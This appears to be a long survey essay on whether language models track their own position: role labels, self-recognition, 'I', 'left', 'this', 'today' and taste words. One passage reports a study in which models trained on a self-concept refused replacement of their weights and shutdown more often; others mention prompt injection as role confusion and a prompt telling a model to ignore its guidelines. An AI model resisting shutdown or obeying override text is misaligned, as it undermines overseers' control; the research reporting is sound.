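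Khadangi's objection, like Guillot's example of a stone at the centre of a world, is a good reason not to infer experience from grammar, but it isn't evidence that experience is absent. He leaves open whether engineers could build a conscious system. His theory requires a single continuing physical process that remains subject to the effects of its earlier choices and can't pass them to a copy. That seems to rule out a thread that one machine rebuilds from another's transcript. Khadangi tested whether researchers can distinguish continuing a process from copying it, and says the results are not evidence that any model is conscious.

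### Understanding a point of view without having one

In *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, Rousse distinguishes the basic awareness that comes with any experience from reflective self-consciousness. Reflective self-consciousness involves a unified standpoint from which a subject can take a position on how things are and revise it for good reasons. If understanding a user's perspective means weighing it against one's own, a system without such a standpoint couldn't do it. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) defends a less demanding view of conversation, on which a real exchange can take place even if the model lacks human-like subjective understanding, because what happens in the exchange depends on both sides and on how people interpret the model's words.

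People can sometimes compare two perspectives without using their own. A mediator can explain to two neighbours that the fence on one's left is on the other's right, wherever the mediator is standing. A chatbot might do the same using only a description of the neighbours and their gardens.

But users also ask "Can you see what I'm pointing at?", and then one of the two positions is the chatbot's. To answer correctly, it has to distinguish the input it has received from what is in front of the user, and treat that input as its own situation, just as the man on the bus had to realise that the foot was under his own shoe. A system that does this reliably may already have a point of view, or it may only have learned to describe one correctly.

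## Do language models tell their own position from a user's?

A chatbot recommending a restaurant has to identify who said "I'm allergic to nuts", because the remark should affect the recommendation only if it came from the user. People seldom confuse hearing a sentence with saying it, but a language model receives the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, as one long text. Software called a chat template labels each message as coming from the user, the assistant (the role the model plays) or the system (the developer's standing instructions).

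In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what models do with these labels. They distinguish two abilities. A model has a "self-index" if its internal states set assistant messages apart from all others, and "self-reference" if it can also report which messages are its own. They compare these abilities to those of animals. A singing cricket suppresses its response to its own chirps, but researchers have reported that only a few species, such as chimpanzees and magpies, recognise themselves in a mirror.

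### One text in three roles

Li and colleagues used 150 dull descriptions, such as an account of a ledger page with three entries, with no "I", "you" or instructions in them. They put each description into a conversation as an assistant message, then as a user message, then as a system message. The wording stayed the same, so any difference in the model's internal states had to come from the role label and its formatting.

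Since internal states are lists of numbers, one can measure how far apart two of them are. If D_US is the distance between the user and system versions of a text, and D_AU and D_AS are the distances from the assistant version to each of them, the ratio for the assistant role is

R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

A small ratio means the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is farther away. Li and colleagues calculated the same ratio for the other two roles. They counted a layer as carrying the mark if the assistant's ratio was the smallest of the three in at least 80% of the texts held back for testing. They counted a model as having a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third carried the mark.

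Of 25 models whose developers publish the trained network, 13 had a self-index. Li and colleagues also asked each model who had written the message, with "You (the AI assistant)", "The user" and "The system" as the options. Seven models recognised their own messages, and all seven were among the 13 with the mark. If the two abilities were unrelated, the probability of this would be

(13 choose 7) / (25 choose 7) ≈ 0.004

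A model can have the mark and still not recognize the assistant's messages as its own. GLM-4.6V-Flash had the mark at all 40 layers, but when it answered without reasoning first, it gave "you" nearly the same probability for assistant messages (0.55) as for the others (0.54).

"Recognised" also covers very different levels of success, because a model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for either other kind. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b answered "you" for 97% of the assistant messages and none of the others. EXAONE-4.0.1-32B also passed, with 17% of the assistant messages and at most 5% of either other kind.

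Formatting explains part of the result. The templates of all seven successful models add something else to an assistant message, such as an empty block where the model's reasoning would go. When Li and colleagues removed the empty block for Qwen3.8-27B, the probability of "you" for assistant messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10 if the model answered at once. When it reasoned first, it still identified 63% of them as its own. Formatting can't explain everything, because phi-4 has the mark without these additions. Gemma-4-31B, whose template also adds nothing, recognised its messages in a second version of the test, where they answered a user's request instead of opening the conversation.

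### Editing the mark

A model could encode whether a text is the assistant's or the user's without using that information. To test this, Li and colleagues took six of the models that had passed and found the eight directions at each layer along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then ran a model on an assistant message but replaced its values along those directions with the values from the user version. The models largely stopped claiming the message as their own, and "you" fell to at most 7%.

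The opposite edit made models claim messages that carried the user's label, but its effect varied by model. It closed 60% of the gap between answers for the two kinds of message in gpt-oss-20b, but only 9% in GLM-5.3-Flash. Editing eight random directions changed the rate of "you" by at most 15 points. The edited models still reported the last number in the message and multiplied two-digit numbers correctly at least 93% of the time, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

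The edits also covered the question that followed the message, where a model might already be preparing its answer. But in the Qwen and gpt-oss models, most of the effect came from the few tokens that close the message. Language models process text in order, so these models evidently register the source of a message before they reach the question about it.

### A game about who "I" is

In another experiment, the models had to act on an indexical. The system message describes a game in which a "setter" thinks of a number and a "guesser" tries to guess it. A later message reads, for example, "I'm the setter for this game", and the user then tells the model to take its turn. If that announcement carries the assistant's label, the model is the setter and should reply "Go ahead". If it carries the user's label, the model should guess a number. Nobody asks the model who wrote the announcement,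 but it has to work out whether "I" refers to the player about to move, much as the man on the bus had to realise that "you" meant him.

In trial games without edits, four of the six models always took the correct role. MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B and EXAONE-4.0.1-32B nearly always played the setter, whoever had made the announcement. Li and colleagues then edited the four successful models and tested them with two versions of the rules. The second version included an instruction to answer directly any question that wasn't a move. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often each model played the setter, with a slash between the results for the two versions.

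| Model | Assistant's announcement, mark removed | User's announcement, mark added |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | −53 / −36 | +56 / +72 |
| gpt-oss-120b (second version only) | −100 | +20 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | −8 / 0 | +52 / +66 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with reasoning | −41 / −4 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, without reasoning | 0 / 0 | +5 / +25 |

Li and colleagues correctly predicted the direction of every change, and random edits moved the figures by at most 2 points. They conclude that the models use the same mark for the game and for the question about authorship. The results fit this well for gpt-oss-20b but less well for Qwen3.8-27B without reasoning. The kind of edit that stopped Qwen from identifying its messages as its own didn't change its role in any game, so it presumably had some other information about who had made the announcement.

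On the functional account, the mark in gpt-oss-20b is a stronger candidate for self-locating belief than a thermostat's state. It depends on whose message the model is reading, and it affects the model's predictions, its answers about authorship and the side it takes in a game. This is good evidence for a simple self-locating state, but the state locates a side in a conversation, and a model could have it without any idea of the date or of where its user is. Li and colleagues don't address experience because, they say, there is no accepted way to test for it from outside.

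Li and colleagues wrote the announcements and other messages that the models identified as their own, and the template assigned these texts to the assistant. The researchers defend this by pointing out that a deployed model also depends on its record to identify what it has written. In this respect, a model is like a person with no memory who accepts everything in her diary, including a page someone else added.

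### Recognising text without a label

G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested models on text the models had written themselves. Five models answered the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. The researchers measured entropy, which is low when a model's predictions concentrate on a few possible next tokens and high when they are spread over many. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The version of Llama 3.1 70B trained only to predict text showed no such difference.

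Saved versions of OLMo-3 32B show that a model's response to its own text can depend on the assistant's label at first and later become independent of it. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, the effect appeared only when the text carried the assistant's label. After further training on pairs of better and worse answers, it also appeared when the text carried the user's label or no label.

The model may still be responding to a style. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) asked Llama 3.1 70B whether it had written various one-sentence summaries. It gave "me" a probability of about 0.85 to 0.88 for its own summaries and close to zero for those by people. For summaries it had written while playing a librarian, the probability was 0.89, but for those it had written while playing a pirate, it was 0.05. The same network wrote both, so G. concludes that the model recognises the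 assistant character. This result favours the view that a chatbot's "I" refers to the character rather than the model.

Tests that ask models directly have given mixed results. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), models that had to say which of ten systems had written a text did about as well as chance. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that when recognition does succeed, the model may be comparing the text with traces of what it had been about to write, much as Wu and Xiao's agents compared an echo with the signal they had chosen.

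When a message's label and its writing style suggest different speakers, the model's internal representation of who is speaking follows the style, according to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026). Li and colleagues' neutral descriptions avoided this conflict, so their results may overstate how well models keep the two sides apart when a user writes like an assistant. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in long conversations between two AI agents. In *Echoing*, they report that agents sometimes abandoned their assigned roles and mirrored their partners, in up to 70% of conversations for some models and tasks.

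### Where a model's "I" comes from

Knowing which messages are one's own is a small part of what people express with "I". Chatbots also write sentences about what they are. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) investigated where these sentences come from by examining 66 versions of two small models, Pythia-410M and OLMo 2 1B, saved at different points as they learned to predict text. She then followed OLMo through its later training as an assistant.

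Across 42,500 continuations, the Pythia versions referred to themselves as an AI only 62 times, and Šekrst judged all 62 to be accidental. The early OLMo versions did so more often, but 74% of those cases came from prompts that asked for the next line of a story about a chatbot. She says these models can write about machines that talk about themselves, but can't speak as one.

After fine-tuning on example dialogues, OLMo called itself an AI in 31% of its continuations, up from 2%. The phrase "as an AI language model" occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens in those dialogues, compared with 0.28 times per billion in a collection similar to OLMo's pretraining data. It never occurs in the 383 billion tokens of Pythia's training text. The finished model called itself an AI in 34% of continuations, but only 5% when Šekrst left out the chat template, so it speaks as an AI mainly when the format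 marks the speaker as an assistant.

Even with the template, the finished model described itself inconsistently. When Šekrst asked it to write a diary entry as itself, 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with details such as waking to birdsong or jogging through the park. It could write about an AI's day, and did so in 12 of 25 entries when she asked for a fictional AI's diary. It answered that it was not conscious in 23 of 25 replies to a plain question, but that it was in 19 of 25 when she told it to ignore its guidelines. A model this small may not be typical, and Šekrst acknowledges that a larger assistant might write a different diary.

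She proposes two conditions that a first-person report has to meet before it can count as evidence for what it reports.

In a self-report, "I" must refer to the system that produces the report. If a language model writes a diary entry about going jogging, the entry is not a report about the model's day, because the model did not go jogging. Šekrst thinks that models without assistant training fail this condition. She makes the weaker claim that a trained assistant's descriptions of itself change too much with the wording of the question to be a single account of one thing.

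The causal condition is that the state a report describes must have helped produce the report. A recording of someone saying "It's raining" is no evidence about today's weather, even if it happens to be raining. The people who choose between a model's answers during training can't observe its internal states, so the training would have produced the same denials of consciousness whether they were true or false. A trained denial is therefore no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. Šekrst says only that nobody has shown the condition to be met. People also learn from others how to talk about their feelings, but there is independent evidence that their reports vary with their states.

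To show that a model's report meets the causation condition, researchers must identify an internal state without relying on the model's reports, change it while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the report changes. Li and colleagues came close to this for a much more modest report. They found the mark by comparing labels rather than the models' answers, and changing it changed the answers. When gpt-oss-20b answers that it wrote a message, an internal state that registers the message's source helps to produce that answer. No comparable evidence supports what OLMo writes about its consciousness. Šekrst also requires a report to stay the same when irrelevant features of the prompt change, and Qwen3.8-27B's claims depended heavily on an empty block.

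### Training a model on what "I" refers to

If fine-tuning can teach a model to use the word "I", it may also be able to teach it a view of what "I" refers to. In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five models to identify with one of five things: their weights, the running process, the family of related models, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 questions and answers about what it was and when it would cease to exist. They removed anything from this training data that expressed a wish or implied that ceasing to exist would be bad.

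The trained versions nevertheless became more protective of whatever they identified with. When a maintainer proposed to replace a model's weights and delete every copy of the old ones, the versions that identified with their weights refused 45 percentage points more often than the originals. When a proposal affected something they had not learned to identify with, the trained versions usually became more likely to accept it.

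Their answers also depended on whether what they identified with would survive elsewhere. The versions that identified with their weights approved a shutdown in 74% of cases if an identical copy would take over the work, and in 18% if an unrelated model would. The versions that identified with the running process approved only 11% and 5% respectively, as expected, since that process ends either way. None of this was in the training answers. A belief about what one is should combine with other dispositions in this way to produce choices that nobody taught.

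The models chose between options in short written scenarios and could not act on their choices. Hao and Ho trained each version only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. The comparison with the original gpt-oss-120b is also weak, because that model refused to decide in most cases and gave a usable answer about its weights in only 9 of 64 attempts.

Having such a belief doesn't make it true. Heimson would act like Hume in many situations because he believed he was Hume, and Hao and Ho could get the same original model to identify with its weights or with a single running process by changing the 1,200 training examples. The original models called an identical copy "me" in under 1% of answers. After training, the versions that identified with their weights did so in 70%, and those that identified with the running process never did. A model's answers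 are therefore poor evidence for any of the candidates. But a model can play the guessing game correctly without settling the question, just as people use "I" without agreeing on whether a perfect copy of them would be them.

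## Can models work out words such as "here", "that" and "left" from another position?

A chat template labels which side wrote each message, but a photograph has no such label for whose left a speaker means, so a model has to work this out from where people stand and which way they face. Suppose each position is written as (distance east, distance north). A camera at (0, 0) faces north, a speaker at (0, 2) faces south towards the camera, and a cup stands at (1, 1).

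If a viewer faces the direction f = (a, b), the direction to her right is r = (b, −a). Subtracting her position from the cup's gives d. Multiplying the matching numbers in d and r and adding the results gives the dot product d · r, which is positive if the cup is on her right and negative if it is on her left.

| Viewer | f | r | d | d · r | Side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera at (0, 0), facing north | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | Right |
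| Speaker at (0, 2), facing south | (0, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, −1) | −1 | Left |
| Speaker at (2, 0), facing west | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 | Right |

The cup on the camera's right is therefore on the left of the speaker facing the camera. Swapping left and right would also give this answer, but it would fail for the speaker facing west, who has the cup on her right, as the camera does. The calculation needs only positions and directions, so a system could do it without the readiness to move that Evans tied to "left".

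### Indexicals in reported speech

Reported speech can also require a change of position. If John says "Peter says that I am smart", "I" refers to John, but if he says "Peter says, 'I am smart'", it refers to Peter, because English speakers interpret indexicals inside a direct quotation from the quoted person's position. In *Un-considering Contextual Information*, Oğuz, Bakman and Yaldiz (2025) tested whether models follow this rule. Their English Indexical Dataset has 1,600 multiple-choice questions, 400 each for "I", "you", "here" and "tomorrow".

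Every sentence appeared with and without quotation marks, and after each of two background descriptions. One described Peter as arrogant, which suggests that he is praising himself, and the other described him as kind and supportive, which suggests that he is praising the speaker. The background should make no difference, because the presence or absence of quotation marks determines who "I" refers to. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3, all from 2024.

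The models did best with "I". Without quotation marks, they chose the right person 99% of the time on average. With quotation marks, GPT-4o and Gemini stayed above 94% and Claude scored 89%. DeepSeek scored at most 78%, falling to 17% when the background favoured the wrong person.

"You" was harder. All four models tended to follow the background, and all four did worse when there were quotation marks. Gemini scored 92% without quotation marks but dropped to the level of the others with them.

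When sentences with "here" had no quotation marks, accuracy was above 96% after one kind of background and below 2% after the other. Quotation marks helped this time, but scores with them ranged from about 37% for GPT-4o to over 97% for DeepSeek.

For "tomorrow", neither the background nor the quotation marks made much difference to the models' answers. GPT-4o chose the day after the report 94% of the time and DeepSeek 83%. Claude and Gemini always chose it, so they got every question right without quotation marks and every question wrong with them. If a manager emailed "The form is due tomorrow" on Monday and an employee quoted this to a chatbot with the same habit on Thursday, the chatbot would put the deadline on Friday instead of Tuesday.

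Oğuz and colleagues call the models' performance on "I" almost human-like, but they didn't test any people. The lack of a human comparison matters most for "here", which people use loosely. Someone who writes "Anna loved Lisbon. She said that life was slower here" could mean Lisbon even when writing from Leeds. Human readers might also rely on the background to interpret "here", so some of the models' errors may be readings that many people would share. The errors with "tomorrow" are harder to explain this way, because a quoted "tomorrow" has a clear meaning.

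### "This" and "that" across a table

*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, 2026) compares models with people on demonstratives, words such as "this" and "that". The human participants, 160 native speakers of English and 160 of Chinese, answered questions about short scenes. In one, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table with three plates of fruit, one near Ava, one near Irie and one in the middle. The participant plays Ava. Either Ava or Irie says "Eat this plate of fruit" or "Eat that plate of fruit", someone does so, and the participant says which plates still have fruit on them.

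If Irie says "this plate", she presumably means the one near her, so Ava's plate and the middle one remain. The table shows how often people and models gave the answer that fits the speaker's position, which is the nearest plate for "this" and the farthest for "that". Each group of people answered in its own language, and the models' figures are from the English questions.

| Speaker and word | English speakers | Chinese speakers | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek V3.1 | Qwen3 Max |
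|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ava: "this" | 76.5% | 84.5% | 72% | 48% | 62% | 22% | 20% |
| Ava: "that" | 81.5% | 52% | 30% | 34% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Irie: "this" | 62.5% | 86% | 60% | 48% | 36% | 10% | 0% |
| Irie: "that" | 64% | 53% | 30% | 24% | 16% | 4% | 2% |

People didn't always take the speaker's position either. When Irie spoke, about a third of the English speakers answered as if the words had come from Ava's end of the table. Chinese speakers switched position easily for "this", but split almost evenly over which plate "that" referred to, whoever was speaking. Wang, Chersoni and Huang therefore don't treat any answer as correct, and compare the distribution of models' answers with that of people's.

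The models differed from people mainly in how often they answered "All of the above", meaning that all three plates still had fruit. On the English questions, GPT-5.1 gave this answer 20% to 46% of the time, depending on the speaker and the word, and Qwen3 Max gave it 76% to 84% of the time. People almost never did. Wang, Chersoni and Huang conclude that models don't grasp that "this" and "that" exclude each other. But "All of the above" is wrong whichever plate the speaker meant, because somebody has eaten the fruit on one of them. A model could give this answer because it misunderstood the puzzle rather than the word "this" or "that". The models also gave it often in control questions that added "mine" or "yours", where the owner's position should have determined the answer.

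When Ava said "that plate", Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 48% of the time that only Ava's own plate was left. This is more sensible than it looks, because from Ava's end either of the other two plates could be "that plate", so hers is the only one certain to remain. If this counts as understanding the word, Gemini's score in that row rises from 10% to 58%.

In Chinese, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave clearer evidence of ignoring the speaker's position. Its most common answer was that only the other person's plate was left, both when it was playing the speaker who said "this" (54%) and when the other person said it (60%). The two stand at opposite ends of the table, so the same answer can't fit both cases. In English, adding a pronoun helped. The model gave the expected answer for its own character's words 34% of the time with "that" alone, but 80% when the sentence also contained "of yours", close to the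 89.5% for English speakers.

The newest closed models in the studies discussed here, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in the autumn of 2025. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the results can't show how well the leading models of late 2026 do.

### Left and right at an angle

A test with pictures can measure whether models do something like the calculation with the cup. In *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o4-mini a room from above. A person stood in the room with a number or letter on the floor in front of them, slightly to one side, and the model had to say whether it was on the person's left or right. The researchers rotated the person through a full circle. They drew an arrow to show which way the person was facing, because the models had trouble seeing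 this in trial runs.

The table shows accuracy at different angles between the way the person faces and the way the viewer faces. At 0° their left and right match, and at 180° they are reversed. Guessing would give 50%.

| Angle | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–45° | 72% | 78% | 61% |
| 45–90° | 53% | 59% | 56% |
| 90–135° | 43% | 44% | 50% |
| 135–180° | 25% | 19% | 66% |

o4-mini did best, with between 63% and 86% at each range of angles. GPT-4o's 19% is far worse than guessing, which suggests that it usually gave the side as seen by the viewer. The two models that reason before answering, o3 and o4-mini, have a different weakness. Across the questions about sides and about how the symbol looks to the person, they did better when the two viewpoints matched or were opposite than at the angles in between. Prunty and colleagues think they were using a shortcut such as "swap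 left and right". This fits the example of the cup, where swapping works for the speaker facing the camera and fails for the one facing west. The evidence for the shortcut is indirect, though, and o3's accuracy on the left-right question doesn't vary much.

Prunty and colleagues didn't test people on these pictures, but they cite earlier work in which adults did the original version of the task with high accuracy. The adults took longer as the angle grew, as if they were imagining themselves turning.

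In a second task, a person on the far side of a set of shelves asks the model for an object. Some compartments have closed backs, so only the model can see what is in them. She might ask for the rightmost blue shirt "from my point of view" or "from your point of view", so the model can't succeed by always swapping left and right. The model also has to ignore any blue shirt she can't see, since she wouldn't be asking for it.

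o3 coped quite well with direction. When requests used the speaker's point of view, its accuracy was 85% for words such as "topmost", which mean the same from both sides, and 77% for "leftmost" and "rightmost". For o4-mini, the corresponding figures were 76% and 11%. But o3 fell from 97% to 37% when a hidden object also fitted the description. It was much better at converting the speaker's left than at taking account of what she could see, and a listener needs both to work out what she means.

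The same pattern appeared when the researchers replaced the picture with a plan made of typed characters, although accuracy was higher overall. Difficulty interpreting the picture therefore can't explain all the errors. The task comes from *Limits on Theory of Mind Use in Adults*, a 2003 study by Keysar, Lin and Barr. As its title suggests, adults don't always use what they know about the speaker's view either.

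### What the monkey sees

The largest of these tests produced the worst results. In *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 103 vision-language models from 35 families, including Llama, LLaVA, InternVL, Gemma and Qwen, on a set of pictures called FlipSet. Each picture shows a white card standing upright on the floor with characters such as "81" printed on the front. A toy monkey sits behind the card, facing it, and the model has to say what the monkey sees on the card.

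For "81", the choices are "18" (which the researchers count as correct), "81" (which repeats the camera's view), and two other wrong answers, "78" and "87". Each of the 28 strings of characters appears with its choices in 12 different orders. Guessing would give 25%, but the models averaged 8.96%, and more than nine in ten scored below 25%. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, reached 33.9%. The models chose the camera's view in 75.88% of all answers, or about 83% of the wrong ones.

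The researchers gave 24 of the models two control tasks with the same pictures. The models averaged 90.4% when asked only whether the monkey's view differs from the camera's, and 26.1% when asked what the characters would look like after a half turn, with no mention of the monkey's view. They averaged 10.3% on the main question.

Wang, Li and colleagues argue that the models have two abilities, recognising that the views differ and rotation, but fail to combine them. If the main question requires both, a model's expected score is the product of its scores on the control tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct scored 1.000 on the first and 0.505 on the second, so its expected score was 0.505, but its actual score was 0.339. Of the 24 models, 22 scored lower than expected, and the median shortfall was 52.3%.

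The argument depends on the answer key, which doesn't fit the scene. To get from the camera's side of the card to the monkey's, one has to walk round it. If the card were transparent, this would exchange left and right but leave the top at the top. FlipSet instead scores a half turn in the plane of the card, as if the card lay flat on a table with the monkey on the opposite side, and this also turns the characters upside down. With the centre of the card at (0, 0), a point (x, y) moves as follows:

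- half turn in the card's plane: (x, y) → (−x, −y)
- view through the card from behind: (x, y) → (−x, y)

| On the card | FlipSet's answer | Seen through the card from behind |
|---|---|---|
| 81 | 18 | 18, with the 1 back to front |
| d | p | b |
| q | b | p |
| 89 | 68 | 98, with the 9 back to front |

The two agree closely enough for "81", but not for the other examples. In one of the paper's examples of a mistake, DeepSeek-VL-7B-Chat answered that a "q" looks like a "p" from the opposite side. This counted as wrong because FlipSet's answer key requires "b". The model's answer was right if the card is transparent. If the card is ordinary paper, the monkey may see only a blank back, which is not among the answer choices.

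So the average of 8.96% doesn't measure how well the models can take the monkey's view, and the shortfall doesn't show that they fail to combine two abilities. A model that was good at half turns but correctly didn't treat the monkey's view as a half turn would also score below the product.

The finding that models repeat the camera's view is more robust, since "d" is wrong on both interpretations. Oddly, models usually recognise that the monkey sees something different and then choose exactly what the camera sees. But the question may have confused them, and Wang, Li and colleagues do not report how people answer it. Someone who thought the card was opaque might take the question to be about what the card says, and choose "81".

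### Training models to change viewpoint

In *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, Leonard and Murray (2026) tried to correct this tendency by training LLaVA-1.5-13B to write down where a person's shoulders and hips are in a picture, and then which way the person faces, before answering a question about that person's left and right. The model wrote these facts in new tokens that the researchers had added to its vocabulary. If the person's right shoulder is on the right of the picture, they are facing away from the camera, and their left and right match the camera's. If the right shoulder is on the left, they are facing the camera, and their left and right are reversed.

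The original model got every question wrong on computer-generated pictures in which the person's viewpoint was opposite to the camera's. After the most successful version of the training, it got every one right. There were probably only ten such pictures, since the scores move in steps of ten percentage points, so the improvement is less impressive than it sounds. On 45 photographs that the model hadn't seen in training, accuracy for opposite viewpoints rose from 14% to between 84% and 86%.

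A version of the model that learned to write the same information in ordinary words instead of new tokens reached 85% on the computer-generated pictures and 89% on the photographs. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having the model state which way the person faces, in whatever form, though Leonard and Murray think the new tokens are necessary for the full improvement. The original model already had internal units that responded to the person's orientation, so it had some of the information but wasn't using it.

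The training also reduced accuracy from 83% to 58% when the person in the photograph had the same left and right as the camera. Another version recorded the positions and directions of both objects instead of body parts, so that it could also take the viewpoint of an animal or a chair. Its accuracy fell from 80% to 65% when left and right matched the camera's.

*AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) deals with requests that don't mention a viewpoint. "Find the plant right of the sofa" could mean right as the robot sees it or right as someone sitting on the sofa would see it. When the researchers asked existing models where something was, the answers also left out the viewpoint, in 94.6% of cases for Qwen 2.5-VL-7B and 99.3% for GPT-4o. The researchers used about 4,000 examples to train Qwen 2.5-VL-7B, Llama 3.2-V-11B and Gemma 3-V-4B to describe each scene from both viewpoints.

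GPT-4o then graded the descriptions from 1 to 10 against answers that people had checked. For the object's own viewpoint, training raised Qwen's grade from 2.65 to 6.25, while detailed written instructions without training raised it only to 4.16. Training raised Llama's grade from 3.74 to 6.72, but Gemma's only from 3.94 to 4.30.

Chen and colleagues also put Qwen in charge of a simulated robot that had to find objects in an office and a hospital, with ten attempts in each of six situations. Its success rate on requests without a stated viewpoint rose from 57% to 78%. The average hides large differences:

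| Object named in the request | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Table with no front | 100% | 100% |
| Sofa facing the robot | 0% | 100% |
| Chair facing the robot | 20% | 100% |
| Chair facing left | 100% | 80% |
| Person facing the robot | 20% | 40% |
| Wheelchair facing away | 100% | 50% |

Among the objects facing the robot, training helped least with a person, the case that matters most for understanding someone's "my left". The wheelchair facing away has the same left and right as the robot, so the untrained model succeeded without changing viewpoint. The trained model did worse. Leonard and Murray found a similar loss with their photographs. In both studies, training made models better at changing viewpoint but worse in some cases where no change was needed.

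The jump from 0% to 100% for the sofa also depends on the researchers' decision to count only the sofa's own right as correct. An English speaker facing a sofa may well say "right of the sofa" and mean her own right, and the untrained robot would then have gone to the correct plant. When the request included "from your perspective", the untrained model found the correct object near the sofa in 90% of attempts. The training here mainly taught the model which convention to follow. A robot in somebody's home would also have to learn which convention that person uses, or ask.

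### "Today" after the training data ends

If a user writes "today" and the date is in the model's input, the rule for the word is enough to identify the day. But the date may not change the sense of the year that the model absorbed from its training text. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* measured that sense with unfinished sentences such as "In 1960 there". A model that continues with "was" treats 1960 as past, and one that continues "In 2040 there" with "will" treats 2040 as future. The year implied by a model's verbs is the earliest year y for which

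P(was or were | y) < P(is, are or will | y)

For 13 models trained only to predict text, that year was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data. The researchers then tested models that had been further trained as assistants. They stated a current year in the system prompt, trying every year from 1900 to 2250, and checked whether the models changed their verb tenses to match.

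The models' verb tenses usually didn't match the year they had been given. Qwen3.5-9B always repeated the year correctly when asked, but its verbs matched it in only 1.1% of cases. The larger Qwen3.5-27B also always repeated the year correctly and had the best result for verbs, at 53.3%. Gemma 3 12B repeated the year correctly 98.6% of the time, and its verbs matched it 31.1% of the time. A version of OLMo2-1B trained with the year in its system prompt gave the right year 94.6% of the time, but its verbs always implied a year between 2019 and 2030, even when the prompt set the year in Queen Victoria's reign or two centuries in the future.

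These percentages overstate the practical problem, because few users need a chatbot to act as if it were 1900. People usually use a model within a few years of the end of its training data, and the results for those years are less discouraging. OLMo2-1B's data ended in December 2023, and when the prompt gave the year as 2029, its verbs changed in exactly that year. But when the prompt gave 2041, they changed in 2024. We can also learn little from the test about how a model interprets "today" in someone else's message, because the test sentences contain no such word.

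When the input has no date, a model may have to guess the present date from when its training data ends, and models are often wrong about that. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the end dates that models gave for their training data with the dates from their developers. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, nine months earlier than Anthropic's date of January 2025. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021 instead of August 2023. The time that has passed since training puts a guess at the present even further off. If Claude Sonnet 4 assumed it was still April 2024 and a user asked how old her son, born in May 2024, was today, it would have to answer that he hadn't been born yet.

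## Can words about experience be understood without the experience?

A chatbot can learn from its input what day "today" is, but it can't taste soup by reading text. If a friend says "The soup contains saffron", she may have tasted the saffron or just read the menu. But if she says "The soup is tasty", you would assume she has tried it. People make the same assumption about someone who calls a film hilarious or an essay stunning.

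Ninan (2014), in *Taste Predicates and the Acquaintance Inference*, uses the term "acquaintance inference" for a listener's inference that the speaker has first-hand experience of the thing being described. *Acquaintance content & obviation* (Anand and Korotkova, 2018) illustrates it with a scene from the film *Stranger Than Paradise*, in which a man describes Cleveland as a beautiful city with a big, beautiful lake, then admits he has never been there.

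### When "tasty" suggests tasting

Speakers can easily avoid giving this impression. The table adapts examples from Ninan (2023), *An Expressivist Theory of Taste Predicates*, where most of them are about crème caramel.

| What the speaker says | Does it suggest that she has tasted the soup? |
|---|---|
| The soup is tasty | Yes |
| The soup isn't tasty | Yes |
| The soup is said to be tasty | No |
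| The soup must be tasty | No |
| The soup might be tasty | No |
| If the soup is tasty, Bina will be pleased | No |
| Either the soup is tasty or it isn't | No |

Surprisingly, "The soup isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tasted the soup, just as "The soup is tasty" does. Most things that a sentence merely suggests disappear when the speaker negates the sentence. For example, "There's a petrol station around the corner" suggests that the station is open, but "There's no petrol station around the corner" doesn't.

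A speaker can use words like "delicious" to convey someone else's experience. Ninan imagines someone asking how Sue's holiday in Sardinia is going and hearing "The seafood is delicious, she loves the beaches". The answer suggests that Sue has eaten the seafood but leaves open whether the speaker has.

Ninan was once sympathetic to the explanation that people should assert only what they know, and that they can normally know whether something is tasty only by tasting it. This would explain why calling a dish "tasty" or "not tasty" suggests that the speaker has tasted it, while saying it "might be tasty" doesn't, because the speaker isn't claiming to know. But suppose a guest at a party says, "Either the crème caramel is delicious or the panna cotta is. I couldn't tell which was which." She has evidently tasted at least one of them. The explanation doesn't predict this, because it covers only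 knowledge about a single dish, and she doesn't know which dessert is delicious.

Ninan now prefers the view that someone who calls a dish delicious expresses her liking for its taste, and nobody can like a taste she has never had. Others treat the inference that the speaker has tasted the dish as part of the sentence's meaning. Kendrick, in *The Acquaintance Inference as Scalar Exhaustification*, argues that "The soup is tasty" entails that the speaker has tried it.

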